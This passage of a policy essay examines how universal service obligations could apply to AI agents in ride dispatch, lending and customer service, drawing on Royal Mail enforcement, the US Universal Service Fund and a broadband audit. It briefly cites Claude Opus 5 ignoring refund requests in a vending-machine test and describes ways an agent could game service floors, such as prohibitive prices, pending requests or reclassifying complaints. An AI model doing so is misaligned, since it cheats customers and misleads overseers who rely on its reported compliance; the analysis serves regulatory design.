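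Ben-Gal and Tzur's system shows how an agent can plan ahead for thinly served places. They first computed the best plan for 1,000 simulated sessions, with every request known in advance, and recorded its decisions in each situation. When a new request arrives, the software finds the most similar recorded situations and uses the decisions recorded for them to choose which area should send a car. In a simulated city with 15 vehicles, this improved their combined score by about 1% over sending the car that could arrive first. It served slightly more people, and served them slightly more evenly. A system like this could help a company meet a service floor cheaply, but the floor would still be needed because the system doesn't guarantee any group a minimum.

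Constrained methods don't always perform best in practice. *HCRide* (2025) reports that Lag-TRPO, a standard constrained method, was less effective than the paper's own ride-hailing system at making service fair between regions, and attributes this partly to poor exploration. A company should therefore test whether its software meets the floor, whatever method it uses.

All these floors are written for an agent that controls only the vehicles. An agent that sets prices can also refuse people by quoting a price so high that nobody accepts it, as the platform does in the robotaxi model in *Dispatching and Pricing in Two-Sided Spatial Queues* (Xu and Yan, 2025). If a floor counted only accepted requests, the agent could quote £500 for a rural trip and report that it had served everyone who agreed to pay.

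### The six parts applied to customer service and lending

A floor on service quality covers only one of the six parts of a universal service obligation. The table shows how all six might look for two other kinds of agent, using illustrative numbers.

| Part | Customer-service agent | Lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Service | An answer, or transfer to a person who can give one | A full review of the application, or a basic product |
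| Who can claim | Every customer | Every adult applicant in the lender's area |
| Quality | 95% of replies within one day, all within five | A decision with reasons within ten days |
| Price | Free | No application fee, capped charges on the basic product |
| Provider | The company that sold the product | The licensed lender |
| Exceptions | Fraud, threats, major outages | Fraud, loans the applicant can't afford |

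Most of this is as easy to state for the customer-service agent as for a postal service, but it is harder to define what counts as an answer. An agent can reply to everyone within seconds without solving anyone's problem, and a company that measured only speed would not notice. When the customer is owed something specific, the floor can require that instead of a reply. Opus 5, the model that ignored refund requests in the vending-machine test, would have violated a rule requiring "a refund for a faulty product within ten days", but it might not have violated one requiring only "a reply within ten days".

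Other questions, such as how to get an old heating system working again, have no definite answer to count. For these, the law could guarantee a route to help, such as a conversation with a trained person within one working day. This is a weaker promise, since that person may not solve the problem either, but a company would find it hard to fake. The law also has to treat the company that deals with the customer as the provider, even if it rents its model from another firm. Otherwise each firm could blame the other.

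### Why a lending floor should not be a quota of loans

The choice of which service to guarantee matters much more for a lending agent than for a taxi agent. Refusing a ride nearly always hurts the passenger, but refusing a loan may spare the applicant a debt they can't repay.

The lender in the earlier example earns $100 from each borrower who repays and loses $400 on each one who defaults, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose 100 people with short credit histories apply. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The lender approves only the 20 most likely to repay and expects two defaults and a profit of $1,000.

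A floor requiring the lender to approve 50% of applicants would force it to lend to the next 30, losing $1,500 on them in total. Twenty-one would repay and nine would default, so the floor would help 21 people but put nine into serious difficulty.

Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how loans affect people later. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a lender whose decisions change the people who return to it. A loan may pay for training that leads to a better job, or it may burden the borrower and lower their credit score. The paper cites earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, which found that fairness rules can harm the group they are meant to help.

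Their own results are more favorable to mild rules. They give the lender a combined objective and increase the weight on the worst-off group. If applicants at the lender's break-even point are cheaper to serve next time after being accepted than after being rejected, some extra weight on fairness also lowers the lender's later costs. On American credit-score data, policies with very little weight on fairness were worse than fairer ones for the lender, the applicants or both. But the cost result concerns applicants at the break-even point, so a quota that reaches far below it, as the 50% floor does, may not have this benefit.

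Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that if a lender judges its system by accuracy, its results can improve because applicants have become less likely to repay. A regulator could therefore see better figures from the lender while borrowers were doing worse.

A floor on review avoids much of this. It would forbid the agent to reject anyone before considering further evidence, such as rent payments. Suppose a $75 check reveals with certainty whether an applicant would repay. Checking the 80 applicants whom the lender would otherwise reject would cost $6,000 and find 46 good borrowers, who would bring in $4,600. The lender wouldn't do this voluntarily, because it would lose $1,400. But the review floor would cost slightly less than the approval floor, and it would produce 66 loans with two defaults instead of 50 loans with 11. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because real checks are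 sometimes wrong. Either floor would also turn the lender's $1,000 profit into a loss that somebody would have to cover.

A legislature could also guarantee a basic product that can't leave anyone deep in debt. Under a 2014 European Union directive, anyone legally resident in the EU can open a basic payment account, but the bank doesn't have to lend them money. A lending agent might have to offer every applicant an account, or a small loan with capped charges that builds a repayment record. The small loan would still carry some risk, so the lender should be free to refuse it to people who plainly couldn't repay.

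### Who defines the groups

The company should not choose the groups, because it could hide neglect by merging them. Suppose 80 of the 180 urban requests come from suburbs, and the company combines them with the 20 rural requests in a group called "outside the centre". If the agent serves all 80 suburban requests and five rural ones, it serves 85% of the group. It passes an 80% floor while refusing 75% of rural requests.

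A regulator could instead define groups by whatever makes people expensive to serve. For transport this is mostly distance and density, and for an assistant it may be language. These are fairly easy to record. Income and disability are harder, since the company may not know them and users may not want to disclose them.

Even when a group is well chosen, the agent can meet the group's floor without ever serving some of its members. An 80% floor allows the agent to refuse four of the 20 rural requests each day. If the four longest trips always come from the same farms at the end of the valley, the agent will refuse those farms every day. A floor on average quality would be even worse. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes a group in which 95% of members fall just below the minimum and 5% are far above it. The group's average meets the minimum, although almost nobody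 in it has enough. For this reason, q_g should be the share of people who get adequate service, not their average quality.

Dividing users into smaller groups reveals more neglect but makes the numbers less reliable. Ten areas, five languages and two age bands make 100 groups, and 200 requests a day would give each group an average of two. Ben-Gal and Tzur faced this problem in their simulations and grouped requests only by starting location, so that fewer groups would contain a single request.

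Even with 20 requests a day, chance affects the result. If bad weather and breakdowns are random, a company's system that succeeds 80% of the time in the long run will still serve fewer than 16 of 20 rural requests on about 37% of days. A system that succeeds 70% of the time will serve at least 16 on about 24% of days. Over a month of 600 requests, the two would be easy to tell apart. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports a similar problem in tests of fairness software, in which harm that seemed to fall on particular subgroups was no more concentrated than chance would produce.

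A minimum for each person avoids most of these problems. Royal Mail owes deliveries to every address, so a crofter with no post for a month can tell something is wrong without statistics. A dispatch rule could combine the two, with an 80% floor for each area over a month and a ban on refusing the same household twice in a row. The ban would protect the farms at the end of the valley, but it would be expensive to apply to a few households, so it would need an exception for trips beyond some distance.

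### Instructions in the prompt and limits outside the model

A company could put the floor into the agent's prompt, the written instructions given to its language model, with a line such as "serve at least 80% of rural requests". This takes little work and lets the agent plan how to meet the floor, for example by combining two village trips. But the model may misjudge how many requests it has refused, lose track of the instruction during a long task or give more weight to its profit target. Its developer may also replace it with a version that follows instructions differently, as successive versions of Claude Opus did with refunds.

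The alternative is a limit that the model can't override. Ordinary software between the agent and the dispatch system counts rural trips and refusals, and blocks any refusal that would take service below the floor. For an 80% floor, it could allow one rural refusal for every four rural trips completed. Or it could reserve 32 vehicle-hours a day for rural trips and let the agent assign the other 68 freely. Either rule takes a few lines of code, and an inspector could read it without understanding the model.

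A software limit on the agent covers only the actions that pass through it. If the software blocks refusals but the agent also controls prices, arrival times and cancellations, the agent can accept a rural request and then send a car three hours late. The software therefore has to count trips completed at a permitted price and within a permitted time. It also needs a rule for days when the floor can't be met, such as during a snowstorm, and a person rather than the agent should decide when that rule applies.

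Outside limits work best for things simple software can count, such as trips, days and refunds. They work poorly for the quality of an answer, because a program that could reliably judge whether medical advice in Zulu was correct would need to be about as capable as the assistant it was checking. For services like that, the outside software can still guarantee that every user who asks to speak to a person does so. The quality of the answers would depend on how the developer trained the model and how often somebody tested it.

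## What a floor costs and who pays

With 100 vehicle-hours, the transport company would have to turn away 44 urban passengers to meet its rural floor. In practice it would probably hire more vehicles. Suppose these cost £15 an hour, including drivers. The company needs 122 hours to make 16 rural trips and keep all 180 urban ones, so it pays £330 for the extra 22 hours. Those hours allow 11 rural trips beyond the five it would make anyway, and the added trips bring in £132 in fares. The floor therefore costs the company £198 a day, or £1.10 per urban trip.

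The floor's net cost is how much less profit the company makes with the obligation than without it. The calculation must include any benefits the obligation brings. If a reputation for reaching every village won the company a school contract worth £50 a day in profit, the net cost would fall from £198 a day to £148.

### The dispute over the counterfactual

A company's accounts show its profit with the obligation, but its profit without the obligation has to be estimated, and people can disagree about the estimate even in this small example. The net cost is £198 if the company would otherwise keep all 100 vehicle-hours and use the ten it doesn't need in town for five rural trips. But if it could save £15 for every hour it gave up, it would drop those trips too, because each one takes £30 of vehicle time and earns £12. All 16 rural trips would then result from the floor, at a loss of £18 each,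 and the net cost would be £288. The lower figure suits a company that can't shrink its fleet this month, and the higher one suits a company that can do so by next year.

The range is much wider for a real operator. Ofcom's *A7 Our approach to the net cost calculation* estimates how much more Royal Mail could have earned in 2021–22 if it had been free to deliver letters less often. With deliveries two days a week, Royal Mail would have saved £875 million to £975 million and lost £300 million to £550 million in revenue. Ofcom also accounted for the loss of a tax exemption that comes with the obligation.

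| Basis of the estimate | Net cost to Royal Mail, 2021–22 |
|---|---|
| Letters three days a week without the obligation | £150 million to £500 million |
| Letters two and a half days a week | £225 million to £575 million |
| Letters two days a week | £325 million to £675 million |
| Letters one day a week | £475 million to £850 million |
| Shared costs divided by the work each product needs | A benefit of £457 million |
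| A network that carries only universal service products | £1.9 billion |

The last two rows differ so much because the same postal worker delivers stamped letters and bulk mail from banks. Stamped letters make a profit if they bear only their share of that worker's wages, but a huge loss if they bear nearly all of them. Ofcom rejected both methods and settled on £325 million to £675 million. Royal Mail's *Response to Ofcom's call for input* (2024) accepted the general approach but argued for £475 million to £850 million, the full range for one-day delivery, because it did not consider the one-day estimate much more speculative than the two-day one. It also pointed out that Ofcom had left out the surcharges Royal Mail could add for remote addresses if it were free of the obligation.

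Royal Mail gains from a high estimate, but it is right about the surcharges, since it already adds them to island parcels outside the universal service. Leaving them out also limits what the estimate can show about unprofitable users. Ofcom's hypothetical Royal Mail still delivers to every address and charges no more for the remote ones, so the estimate mostly measures the cost of frequent delivery to everyone and shows little about the cost of serving Shetland.

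Automation could make part of this easier, because a company could replay a day's requests through its dispatch software with the floor switched off and compare the profits. This would work fairly well for daily decisions about vehicles. It would not show how many vehicles the company would own without the floor, or whether residents would move away or buy cars. The company would also have an incentive to choose assumptions that raised its compensation.

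### Four ways to pay

Suppose the company recovers the £198 by raising its urban fare from £10 to £11.10. A rival that serves only the town has no rural losses to cover, so it can undercut the company by up to £1.10 and still earn as much per trip as the company did before the floor. If the rival takes half of the urban passengers and the company cuts its fleet to match, the remaining 90 passengers each have to pay £2.20 towards the rural service, and the higher fare drives more of them away.

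A government can prevent this by keeping the rival out, so the company can keep using urban fares to pay for rural trips. American telephone regulators did something similar before 1996. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) recounts, they set long-distance, business and urban rates high enough to subsidise everyone else, so a New York City brokerage firm helped pay for home telephones in the small town of Fishkill. A protected market needs no new tax, but it hides who pays and deprives urban customers of competition. It also works only while the protected business is profitable enough, which the American postal monopoly no longer is. Jain and Das report a milder version from the Philippines, where licences bundle profitable areas with unprofitable ones.

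Under an industry fund, the rival can enter the market but must contribute. If both companies paid in 11% of their urban fares, the fund would raise the £198 from £1,800 of fares, and the rival could no longer gain by ignoring the villages. It could still win customers by being more efficient. Urban passengers would probably bear most of the levy, and some of them are poorer than the rural passengers they support.

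General taxation spreads the cost over many more people and can take more from those with higher incomes. It also doesn't raise urban fares. But the subsidy then has to compete with hospitals and schools for money in every budget.

Finally, a government can auction the rural service and award it to whoever asks for the smallest subsidy. Suppose a minibus company has 22 idle vehicle-hours that cost £8 each to use. It could carry the 11 extra passengers for a subsidy of £44 instead of £198. The government would not have to work out anyone's counterfactual, because companies would reveal something about their costs in their bids. It would still need a fund or taxes to pay the winner. Jain and Das report that Argentina, Chile, Australia and New Zealand had all used such auctions by about 2001, paying winners once they had met their targets.

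Auctions work badly with only one bidder, and they can reward companies that promise too much. In the FCC's 2020 auction of rural broadband subsidies, bidders won $9.2 billion, to be paid over ten years. In 2022 the FCC rejected the applications of two of the largest winners, LTD Broadband and Starlink, because they had not shown they could deliver what they promised.

### The Universal Service Fund and its shrinking base

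The American Universal Service Fund is an industry fund that spends about $8 billion a year on rural networks and on discounts for low-income households, schools, libraries and rural health care. Each quarter the FCC sets a contribution factor, the share of certain revenues that telecommunications companies must pay:

contribution factor = projected cost of the programmes / projected interstate and international telecommunications revenue

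If the programmes cost $2 billion in a quarter and the companies have $10 billion of this revenue, the factor is 20%. If the revenue falls to $5 billion and the programmes cost the same, the factor rises to 40%.

The Universal Service Fund contribution factor rose from 29.0% in the second quarter of 2023 to 42.0% in the last quarter of 2026, according to USAC's *Contribution Factors* (2026). It will reach 48.3% in the first quarter of 2027, the third record in a row, according to Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (2026).

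The contribution factor has risen for so long mainly because the formula counts telephone revenue but not broadband revenue, which now makes up most of the industry's income. Extravagant programmes can't explain the rise, since Dine and Panjwani (2025) found in *Bridging the Gap* that the fund's spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from a peak of $11.6 billion in 2012 to $8.33 billion in 2023. The formula also favours large wireless companies over small telephone companies, because the wireless companies earn much of their money from services that don't count.

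Companies may pass the charge on to customers, but only up to the contribution factor's percentage of the interstate telecommunications part of the bill, according to tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026). At a factor of 42%, a customer with $10 of such charges could pay up to $4.20 extra, with nothing added for broadband. This still gives customers a reason to replace telephone service with internet services that are exempt from the levy, which shrinks the base further.

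Dine and Panjwani discuss three reforms: adding broadband revenue to the base, collecting from other industries that benefit from the network, or replacing the levy with public money. Adding broadband would lower the rate sharply but could also raise the price of the service the fund is meant to make affordable. The Internet Society's *Reforming Contributions to Universal Service* (2023) objects to charging large internet platforms according to their traffic, because this could make the internet more expensive for ordinary users.

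A fund for AI-run services would need a levy that companies could not easily avoid. Charging it only on rides dispatched by AI would encourage a company to put a human dispatcher nominally in charge. A levy on all rides would be harder to avoid and would still work if companies changed their technology.

### What "sufficient" means

Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that Congress had given the FCC an unlimited power to tax, because section 254 sets no maximum rate or amount for the fund and requires only that support be "sufficient". The Supreme Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three in June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, so the FCC must raise enough to pay for universal service but may not raise much more.

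The limit on how much the FCC can collect depends on how clearly the law defines what the money is for, so the Court also had to decide how strictly section 254 limits the services that the fund can support. The majority treated several of the statute's four factors as separate requirements, so a service generally has to be essential, affordable and already bought by a substantial majority of households. It did so even though the statute says that the FCC "shall consider" the factors, which sounds like permission to weigh them against each other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Neil Gorsuch objected in dissent that the statute never really defines universal service, which leaves the FCC to decide how much to collect.

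An American law that copied section 254 for AI would probably inherit the stricter reading. A general assistant could then fail to qualify because too few households had chosen one, even if it had become essential for those who needed it. If the law instead set a vague duty of "adequate AI service", nobody could tell how much money would be sufficient to provide it.

The fund is in court again. On 15 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FCC had no authority to create USAC, the company that has run the fund since the late 1990s. Under the Government Corporation Control Act, an agency needs specific permission from Congress to set up a corporation that acts for it (Clement, 2026, *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission*). The court cancelled the contribution factor for the last quarter of 2025. Companies still have to contribute, but the same reasoning could defeat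 later factors (Lide and Stokes, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*). The FCC has asked the full court to rehear the case and says the ruling could disrupt the fund immediately (Neenan, 2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*). Legislators could avoid this problem by naming the fund's administrator in the law.

### How a uniform price can soften competition

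Even a fully funded obligation can change how companies compete. Valletti, Hoernig and Barros (2002) showed in *Universal Service and Entry* that a uniform price links markets that would otherwise be separate.

Suppose a company serves a town and a valley, each with 100 customers. Every customer costs £5 to serve and will pay up to £10. A rival enters the town but not the valley. If the company could set separate prices, competition would push the town price down towards £5. If it must charge the same price in both places, any cut it makes in the town also applies in the valley, where it has no rival.

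The company can earn £500 by giving up the town and charging £10 in the valley. It would earn more by undercutting the rival and serving everyone only if it could charge more than £7.50. So if the rival sets its price first, it can charge £7.50 in town without being undercut. People in town then pay £2.50 above cost, people in the valley still pay £10, and only the rival gains from the uniform price.

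A duty to cover more remote places can make this worse. With only 25 customers in the valley, the company would lose less by cutting its price, and the rival could safely charge no more than £6. The rival also has a reason to stay out of the valley, because having captive customers there keeps the company from cutting its price to compete for the town.

Capping the uniform price solves much of the problem. If the company could charge no more than £6, valley residents would save £4 each, and the rival's safe price in town would fall to £5.50. The law therefore needs to make the price affordable as well as uniform, as British postal law does.

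### Money for users instead of a duty

Many economists would rather give money to users than impose a duty on companies. Suppose a rural passenger thinks a trip is worth £20. At a fare of £12 she gains £8, but the company loses £18 by carrying her. If the government gave her £10 in cash instead, she would be better off and the help would cost £8 less. A low uniform fare also helps the wealthy owner of a holiday cottage as much as a pensioner on the next farm, while direct support can go to those who need it. Lifeline, one of the Universal Service Fund's programmes, usually takes $9.25 a month off the telephone bills of low-income households.

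This argument is strong where companies already offer the service and some people can't afford it, but weaker where no company is willing to offer it. Residents may also value having a car within reach on days when they don't use it, and a payment per trip doesn't cover that.

Another problem with vouchers that people can spend only on rides is that an agent may still refuse the most expensive trips. A voucher of £18 would make a two-hour rural trip just break even. But a trip to the farms at the end of the valley might take four hours, cost £60 and earn the same £12 fare, so it would need a voucher of £48. An agent that maximised profit would accept the nearer villagers' vouchers and refuse the farms. The government could vary the voucher with distance, but it would need much of the cost information that a net-cost calculation requires. And if only one company served the valley, it could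 raise its fares and keep much of the subsidy.

Some neglect also happens after the customer has paid, and a duty addresses it better than a subsidy does. Vouchers for a future purchase would not have helped the customers whose refund requests Claude Opus 5 ignored.

Direct support is also easier to end. The Affordable Connectivity Program gave low-income American households up to $30 a month towards internet service. About 23 million households had enrolled when its funding ran out in 2024, and Congress did not renew it. An obligation on companies would have been harder to drop so quietly, though economists could fairly reply that governments shouldn't choose a policy because its costs are hidden.

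The two approaches can work together. A duty to serve everyone would stop the agent from choosing among voucher holders, and a payment for each costly user would reduce the company's losses.

### Protection for incumbents

Mueller's history of the telephone supports a more suspicious view of universal service. AT&T adopted the slogan while it was arguing for a monopoly, after competition had done much to bring telephones to rural America. India's telephone monopoly later defended its high long-distance prices by saying they paid for rural service. Jain and Das checked its accounts and found it had invested only about 2% of its revenue in rural lines.

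An industry fund can also give companies an interest in keeping it. The carriers that pay into the American fund supported it before the Supreme Court, where their lawyer said they benefit "quite considerably" from the programme. Many of them also receive money from it.

The Indian case is good evidence against unaudited cross-subsidies but much weaker evidence against universal service in general, because a fund or an auction can pay for a minimum level of service without a monopoly. Denmark kept a uniform letter price while opening the market to any licensed carrier. If the subsidy follows the customer, a new company can receive it by attracting that customer.

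For AI, the greater danger is probably the fixed cost of compliance. If records and audits cost £100,000 a year, they add 10p to the cost of each trip for a company that makes a million trips and £1 for one that makes 100,000, so large companies might welcome such a law. Legislators could exempt small companies, but a dozen exempt companies could take the best urban routes and leave the designated provider with the same problem as before.

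Tradable obligations could avoid this problem. Jain and Das describe a 1999 proposal by Peha under which companies could buy and sell their duties to extend service. Applied to transport, a small urban company could pay another company to carry its share of rural passengers. It would pay at most the £18 a trip it would lose by hiring a car itself, and less if the other company had vehicles nearby. No government had tried the scheme when Jain and Das wrote, and a regulator would have to check that someone made the trips.

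### Who would carry the duty for AI

The law could place the duty on the developer that trains the model, on the company that uses it, or on whichever company already provides a regulated service. For an agent that controls transport, credit or deliveries, the developer is a poor choice. The developer doesn't set the fares, own the vehicles or choose the profit target, and it may not know which villages its customer serves. Its fees would also be too small to fund the floor. If it charged the transport company 20p per trip, it would collect about £39 a day, a fifth of the floor's net cost.

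The company that uses the agent is better placed than the developer to bear the duty. It decides what the agent should maximise, sees who gets refused and collects the fares that could fund a cross-subsidy. If the duty fell on the developer, the company could keep the profit from neglecting rural passengers while the developer paid for it.

Legislators may not need a new universal service obligation where one already exists. Royal Mail has the same duty to deliver to Shetland whether a manager or an AI agent plans the routes, and a British network company that is required to connect a house must still do so if its software rejects the application. Services such as ride-hailing usually have no such obligation, so legislators would first have to decide that the service is essential, then designate a provider or hold an auction. They would also have to cover enough of the net cost to keep the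 provider from leaving the area.

Developers should carry the duty when the AI system is itself the service. Only the developer, not a clinic that rents the model, can choose a tokenizer that makes Amharic cheaper to process or train the model on more Zulu medical text. The case for a universal right to a general assistant is still weak, so this duty would make most sense for models that developers sell for essential uses such as medical advice or benefits claims.

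Developers could also have a smaller duty to the companies that rent their models. An update to the model could make a transport company's service fall below its floor even though the company had changed nothing. A large company could negotiate a contract that required the developer to give notice of updates and pay for any damage they caused. A taxi firm with 20 cars probably couldn't, so the law could require developers to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available while customers test the new one.

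## How compliance could be measured and enforced

Premise 5 is that a regulator can tell whether a provider meets its minimum and can make it improve if it doesn't. Royal Mail has missed its main targets year after year, even though British post ought to be an easy case because the targets are numerical, auditors check the measurements and Ofcom can fine the company.

### Royal Mail's late letters

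Until March 2026, Royal Mail had to deliver 93% of First Class mail and 98.5% of Second Class mail on time. Ofcom judges its performance by independently audited tests of hundreds of thousands of items a year (Ofcom, 2026). It averages the results over the country and over the year from April to March, excluding the Christmas period.

Ofcom excused Royal Mail for the three years to March 2022 because of the pandemic, then fined it £5.6 million for 2022/23. The next year was only slightly better. Royal Mail blamed its finances and delays to a ballot that followed the previous year's strikes. Ofcom (2024) rejected both excuses, reasoning that the company has to manage its finances around its obligations. But because Ofcom has a duty to keep the universal service sustainable, it weighed the harm to customers against Royal Mail's losses of hundreds of millions of pounds when setting the fine.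 It settled on £15 million, then cut it by 30% because Royal Mail admitted liability.

For 2024/25 Royal Mail published a plan to deliver 85% of First Class mail on time, but delivered only 76.5% on time. Ofcom's *Investigation into Royal Mail’s quality of service performance in 2024/25* (2025) raised this figure to 77% after allowing for severe weather and sampling error. The fine was £21 million, again after a 30% discount. In 2025/26, after three fines, both First and Second Class mail were less punctual than the year before. Ofcom opened another investigation on 1 June 2026, which will also look at whether Royal Mail put parcels ahead of letters. Ofcom had apparently not announced a decision by late November.

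| Period | First Class on time | Second Class on time | Targets | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 74.7% | 92.7% | 93% and 98.5% | £10.5 million |
| 2024/25 | 77.0% | 92.5% | 93% and 98.5% | £21 million |
| 2025/26 | 75.7% | 90.2% | 93% and 98.5% | Under investigation |
| First quarter of 2026/27 | 85.0% | 91.4% | 90% and 95% | Judged at year end |
| Second quarter of 2026/27 | 82.5% | 87.2% | 90% and 95% | Judged at year end |

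The last two rows come from EconoTimes' *Royal Mail's Second-Quarter Delivery Rates Fall Below Targets* (2026). First Class delivery has improved but still misses even the lower target that took effect in April 2026. Second Class delivery got worse in the second quarter. Royal Mail says its delivery offices need time to adapt to the new alternate-day pattern, which it began to introduce only in June 2026, after agreeing terms with its union. That may be true, but the charity Citizens Advice calculates that the company is on course to miss its First Class target for the tenth year in a row.

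### Why the fines changed so little

When Ofcom announced the £21 million penalty, Tom MacInnes of Citizens Advice objected that it "risks becoming another operating cost", according to BBC's *Royal Mail fined £21m after post arrived late*. His objection is reasonable. The fine was about 0.6% of the roughly £3.7 billion Royal Mail earns from letters each year, while its improvement plan commits it to investing £500 million over five years, or £100 million a year. A company that compared only the fine with the yearly investment would keep paying the fine, just as the dispatch agent paid £20 a refusal to avoid losing £28. The comparison is a little unfair, since the investment may also cut costs and win customers. Each fine has been about twice the last, so the calculation could change. Nobody knows how late the post would have been without fines.

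Ofcom could impose much larger penalties, because the Postal Services Act allows fines of up to 10% of an operator's turnover from postal services. But Royal Mail lost £419 million in 2022/23 and £348 million in 2023/24, and no other company is ready to deliver letters to every address in Britain. A fine large enough to deter Royal Mail might also damage the service it was meant to improve. This argument for leniency is weaker than it was in 2024. The BBC reported in September 2025 that Royal Mail had returned to profit, and Armstrong (2026), in *Royal Mail earnings jump despite employment cost hikes*, reported rising revenue. Ofcom still seems worried, though. Post & Parcel's *Ofcom* (2026) quotes it as calling the company's financial position "stark" in October.

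The same problem would arise with any designated provider that nobody can replace. A regulator can credibly threaten one of four ride-hailing companies in a city, but it has much less power over the only company willing to serve a remote valley. An auction that keeps a second bidder interested therefore helps with enforcement as well as cost.

Ofcom's fines on Royal Mail go to the Treasury, so people who missed a hospital appointment because of a late letter receive none of the money. Citizens Advice wants Ofcom to block increases in stamp prices while Royal Mail misses its annual targets. That would benefit customers directly and hurt the company more the longer it failed. It would also extend Ofcom's control over prices, since Ofcom caps only the Second Class price and lets Royal Mail set the First Class one. But like the fines, it would take money from a business already under strain.

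Politicians have lost patience with Ofcom as well as with Royal Mail. A parliamentary committee found that Ofcom was improving the postal service too slowly and gave it six months to prove it had the "power and drive" to regulate the service, according to nen.press's *Ofcom is failing to drive fast enough improvements to national postal service*.

### Local targets and limits on delay

A national average can hide a complete failure in a small place. Suppose 1% of First Class letters go to remote islands and the operator delivers 91% of all other letters on time. It could deliver every island letter late and still score 90.1%, just above the new target.

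The First Class targets for individual postcode areas, now 87%, stop Royal Mail from offsetting a bad year in one city with a good year elsewhere. The 99% limits on long delays cover letters that have already missed the headline target. Ofcom added these limits because some letters had taken weeks to arrive (*Reforming the postal service so it delivers what people need*, 2025).

Shetland has no area target and too few letters to affect a national limit on delays, so neither rule protects it. A better design would apply the delay limit in every area, with a longer deadline where the mail has to cross the sea.

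An auditor can measure postal service accurately even in a small place. Shetlanders receive too few letters to count for much in the national average, but an auditor can still send them as many test letters as it needs. If the true on-time rate is 80%, the rate in a sample of 400 test letters will usually be within four percentage points of it, in Lerwick just as in London. The auditor has to send islands far more test letters than their share of the population would suggest, and report each result separately.

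### An address-by-address audit of American broadband

Royal Mail admits that it misses its targets. In the United States, by contrast, companies that took public money to connect rural homes certified that they had done so, but outside researchers found that they had not.

The Connect America Fund, part of the Universal Service Fund, pays one internet provider in each underserved area to build a network. In return, the provider must offer at least 10 megabits per second down and 1 up, at prices reasonably comparable with those in cities. In *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund*, Manda, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2024) checked whether residents could buy the service that companies had certified. They studied a branch of the programme that paid about $10 billion for 6.13 million locations.

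One study used software to enter street addresses into internet providers' websites, as a customer would, and record the plans offered. It covered four companies, AT&T, CenturyLink, Frontier and Consolidated, in 15 states. From each small census area with enough subsidised addresses, it sampled at least 30, or a tenth if that was more. The study collected data on 537,000 subsidised addresses and used 409,268 of them to test the companies' certificates.

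Only 55.45% of the certified addresses could get any service from the company that had certified them, and 33.03% could get a plan that met the speed requirement. The second figure is a share of all the addresses tested, according to the paper's detailed results, although the abstract describes it as a share of served addresses. CenturyLink offered service at 90% of its addresses and AT&T at 32%, although AT&T had certified 10 megabits per second at all of its addresses. Some AT&T customers could get no more than 0.768 megabits per second.

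The companies did comply on price, charging $30 to $55 a month for 10 megabits per second, well below the limit of about $89. But price is the easiest part of the obligation for an outsider to check, and the limit was generous.

Manda and colleagues also found that AT&T's coverage rose with population density in every state they examined except Mississippi. The fund existed to reach sparsely populated places, yet the sparsest areas it paid for were the most likely to go unserved. An AI agent told to collect the subsidy at the lowest cost would produce the same pattern.

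The 33% compliance rate may be too low. More than half of Frontier's addresses could get only a plan with no stated speed, whose terms did not guarantee that customers could "perform any particular Internet activity", and Manda and colleagues counted that plan as noncompliant. If all those lines actually reached 10 megabits per second, the overall rate would rise to roughly half. The researchers also checked addresses after the deadline for building the networks, so some may have had service and lost it. But they recorded advertised speeds, which are often higher than real ones, so the rate could also be too high. These limitations don't come close to explaining why AT&T's own website offered no service at two-thirds of the addresses the company had certified.

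USAC, the fund's administrator, asked for evidence on a random sample of locations each year, but it accepted the companies' own documents, including internal emails that released an address to the sales department. USAC also required speed tests, but these ran only from the homes of existing subscribers, so households that couldn't subscribe were never in the data. An audit of an AI agent that looks only at the customers the agent serves will likewise miss the people it doesn't serve.

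### How a provider can miss a duty and still appear to meet it

An average can hide neglect at particular times as well as in particular places. Suppose the dispatch agent has to serve 80% of its 20 daily rural requests, measured over a 30-day month. Rural trips cost it nothing on quiet days and a great deal on busy ones. It could score exactly 80% by serving all 20 requests on the 24 quietest days and none on the six busiest. Villagers would then have no transport on the days when everyone else most wanted to travel. Exempt periods are even more useful to an optimiser. Ofcom leaves Christmas out of its figures, which is reasonable for a human-run company handling a surge of cards, but an agent that learned of such an exemption could concentrate its cost-cutting in December. A daily or weekly minimum alongside the monthly one would limit both tactics.

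A provider can also redefine the service. Frontier's plan without a specified speed still counted as an "internet service", and India's broken village telephones still counted as coverage. An AI agent that classifies its own work could do this thousands of times a day, for example by recording complaints as feedback, which needs no answer. The customer or a separate program should therefore classify each request.

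A company can delay requests instead of refusing them, especially if the rules count only refusals. Suppose the agent receives 20 rural requests, serves five, refuses one and leaves 14 pending. It has served five of the six requests it decided, or 83%, and meets the floor. Counting every request still open at the deadline as a failure would fix this. A company can also delay one product to benefit another, which is why Ofcom is asking whether Royal Mail favoured parcels, the more competitive business.

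Finally, a regulator can lower the target, as Ofcom did when it cut the First Class target from 93% to 90%. Royal Mail's 85% in the first quarter of 2026/27 therefore missed by five points instead of eight. Ofcom had reasonable grounds for the change. Its research found that people care more about reliability and price than about speed, and it argued that keeping targets tougher than those of comparable European countries would push up stamp prices. Germany's three-day target is 95%, the same as Ofcom's new Second Class target, and Spain's is 93%. Citizens Advice replied, correctly, that relaxing targets "won’t automatically make letter deliveries more reliable".

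Ofcom does not save money when letters are late, so its decision is easier to trust than the US Postal Service's decisions to lower its own standards and targets. But Ofcom has to keep Royal Mail solvent, which gives it some reason to be lenient. Regulators could guard against this by publishing results against the old target for several years after any change, so that everyone can see whether a better score reflects better service.

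### Logs, test customers and access to data

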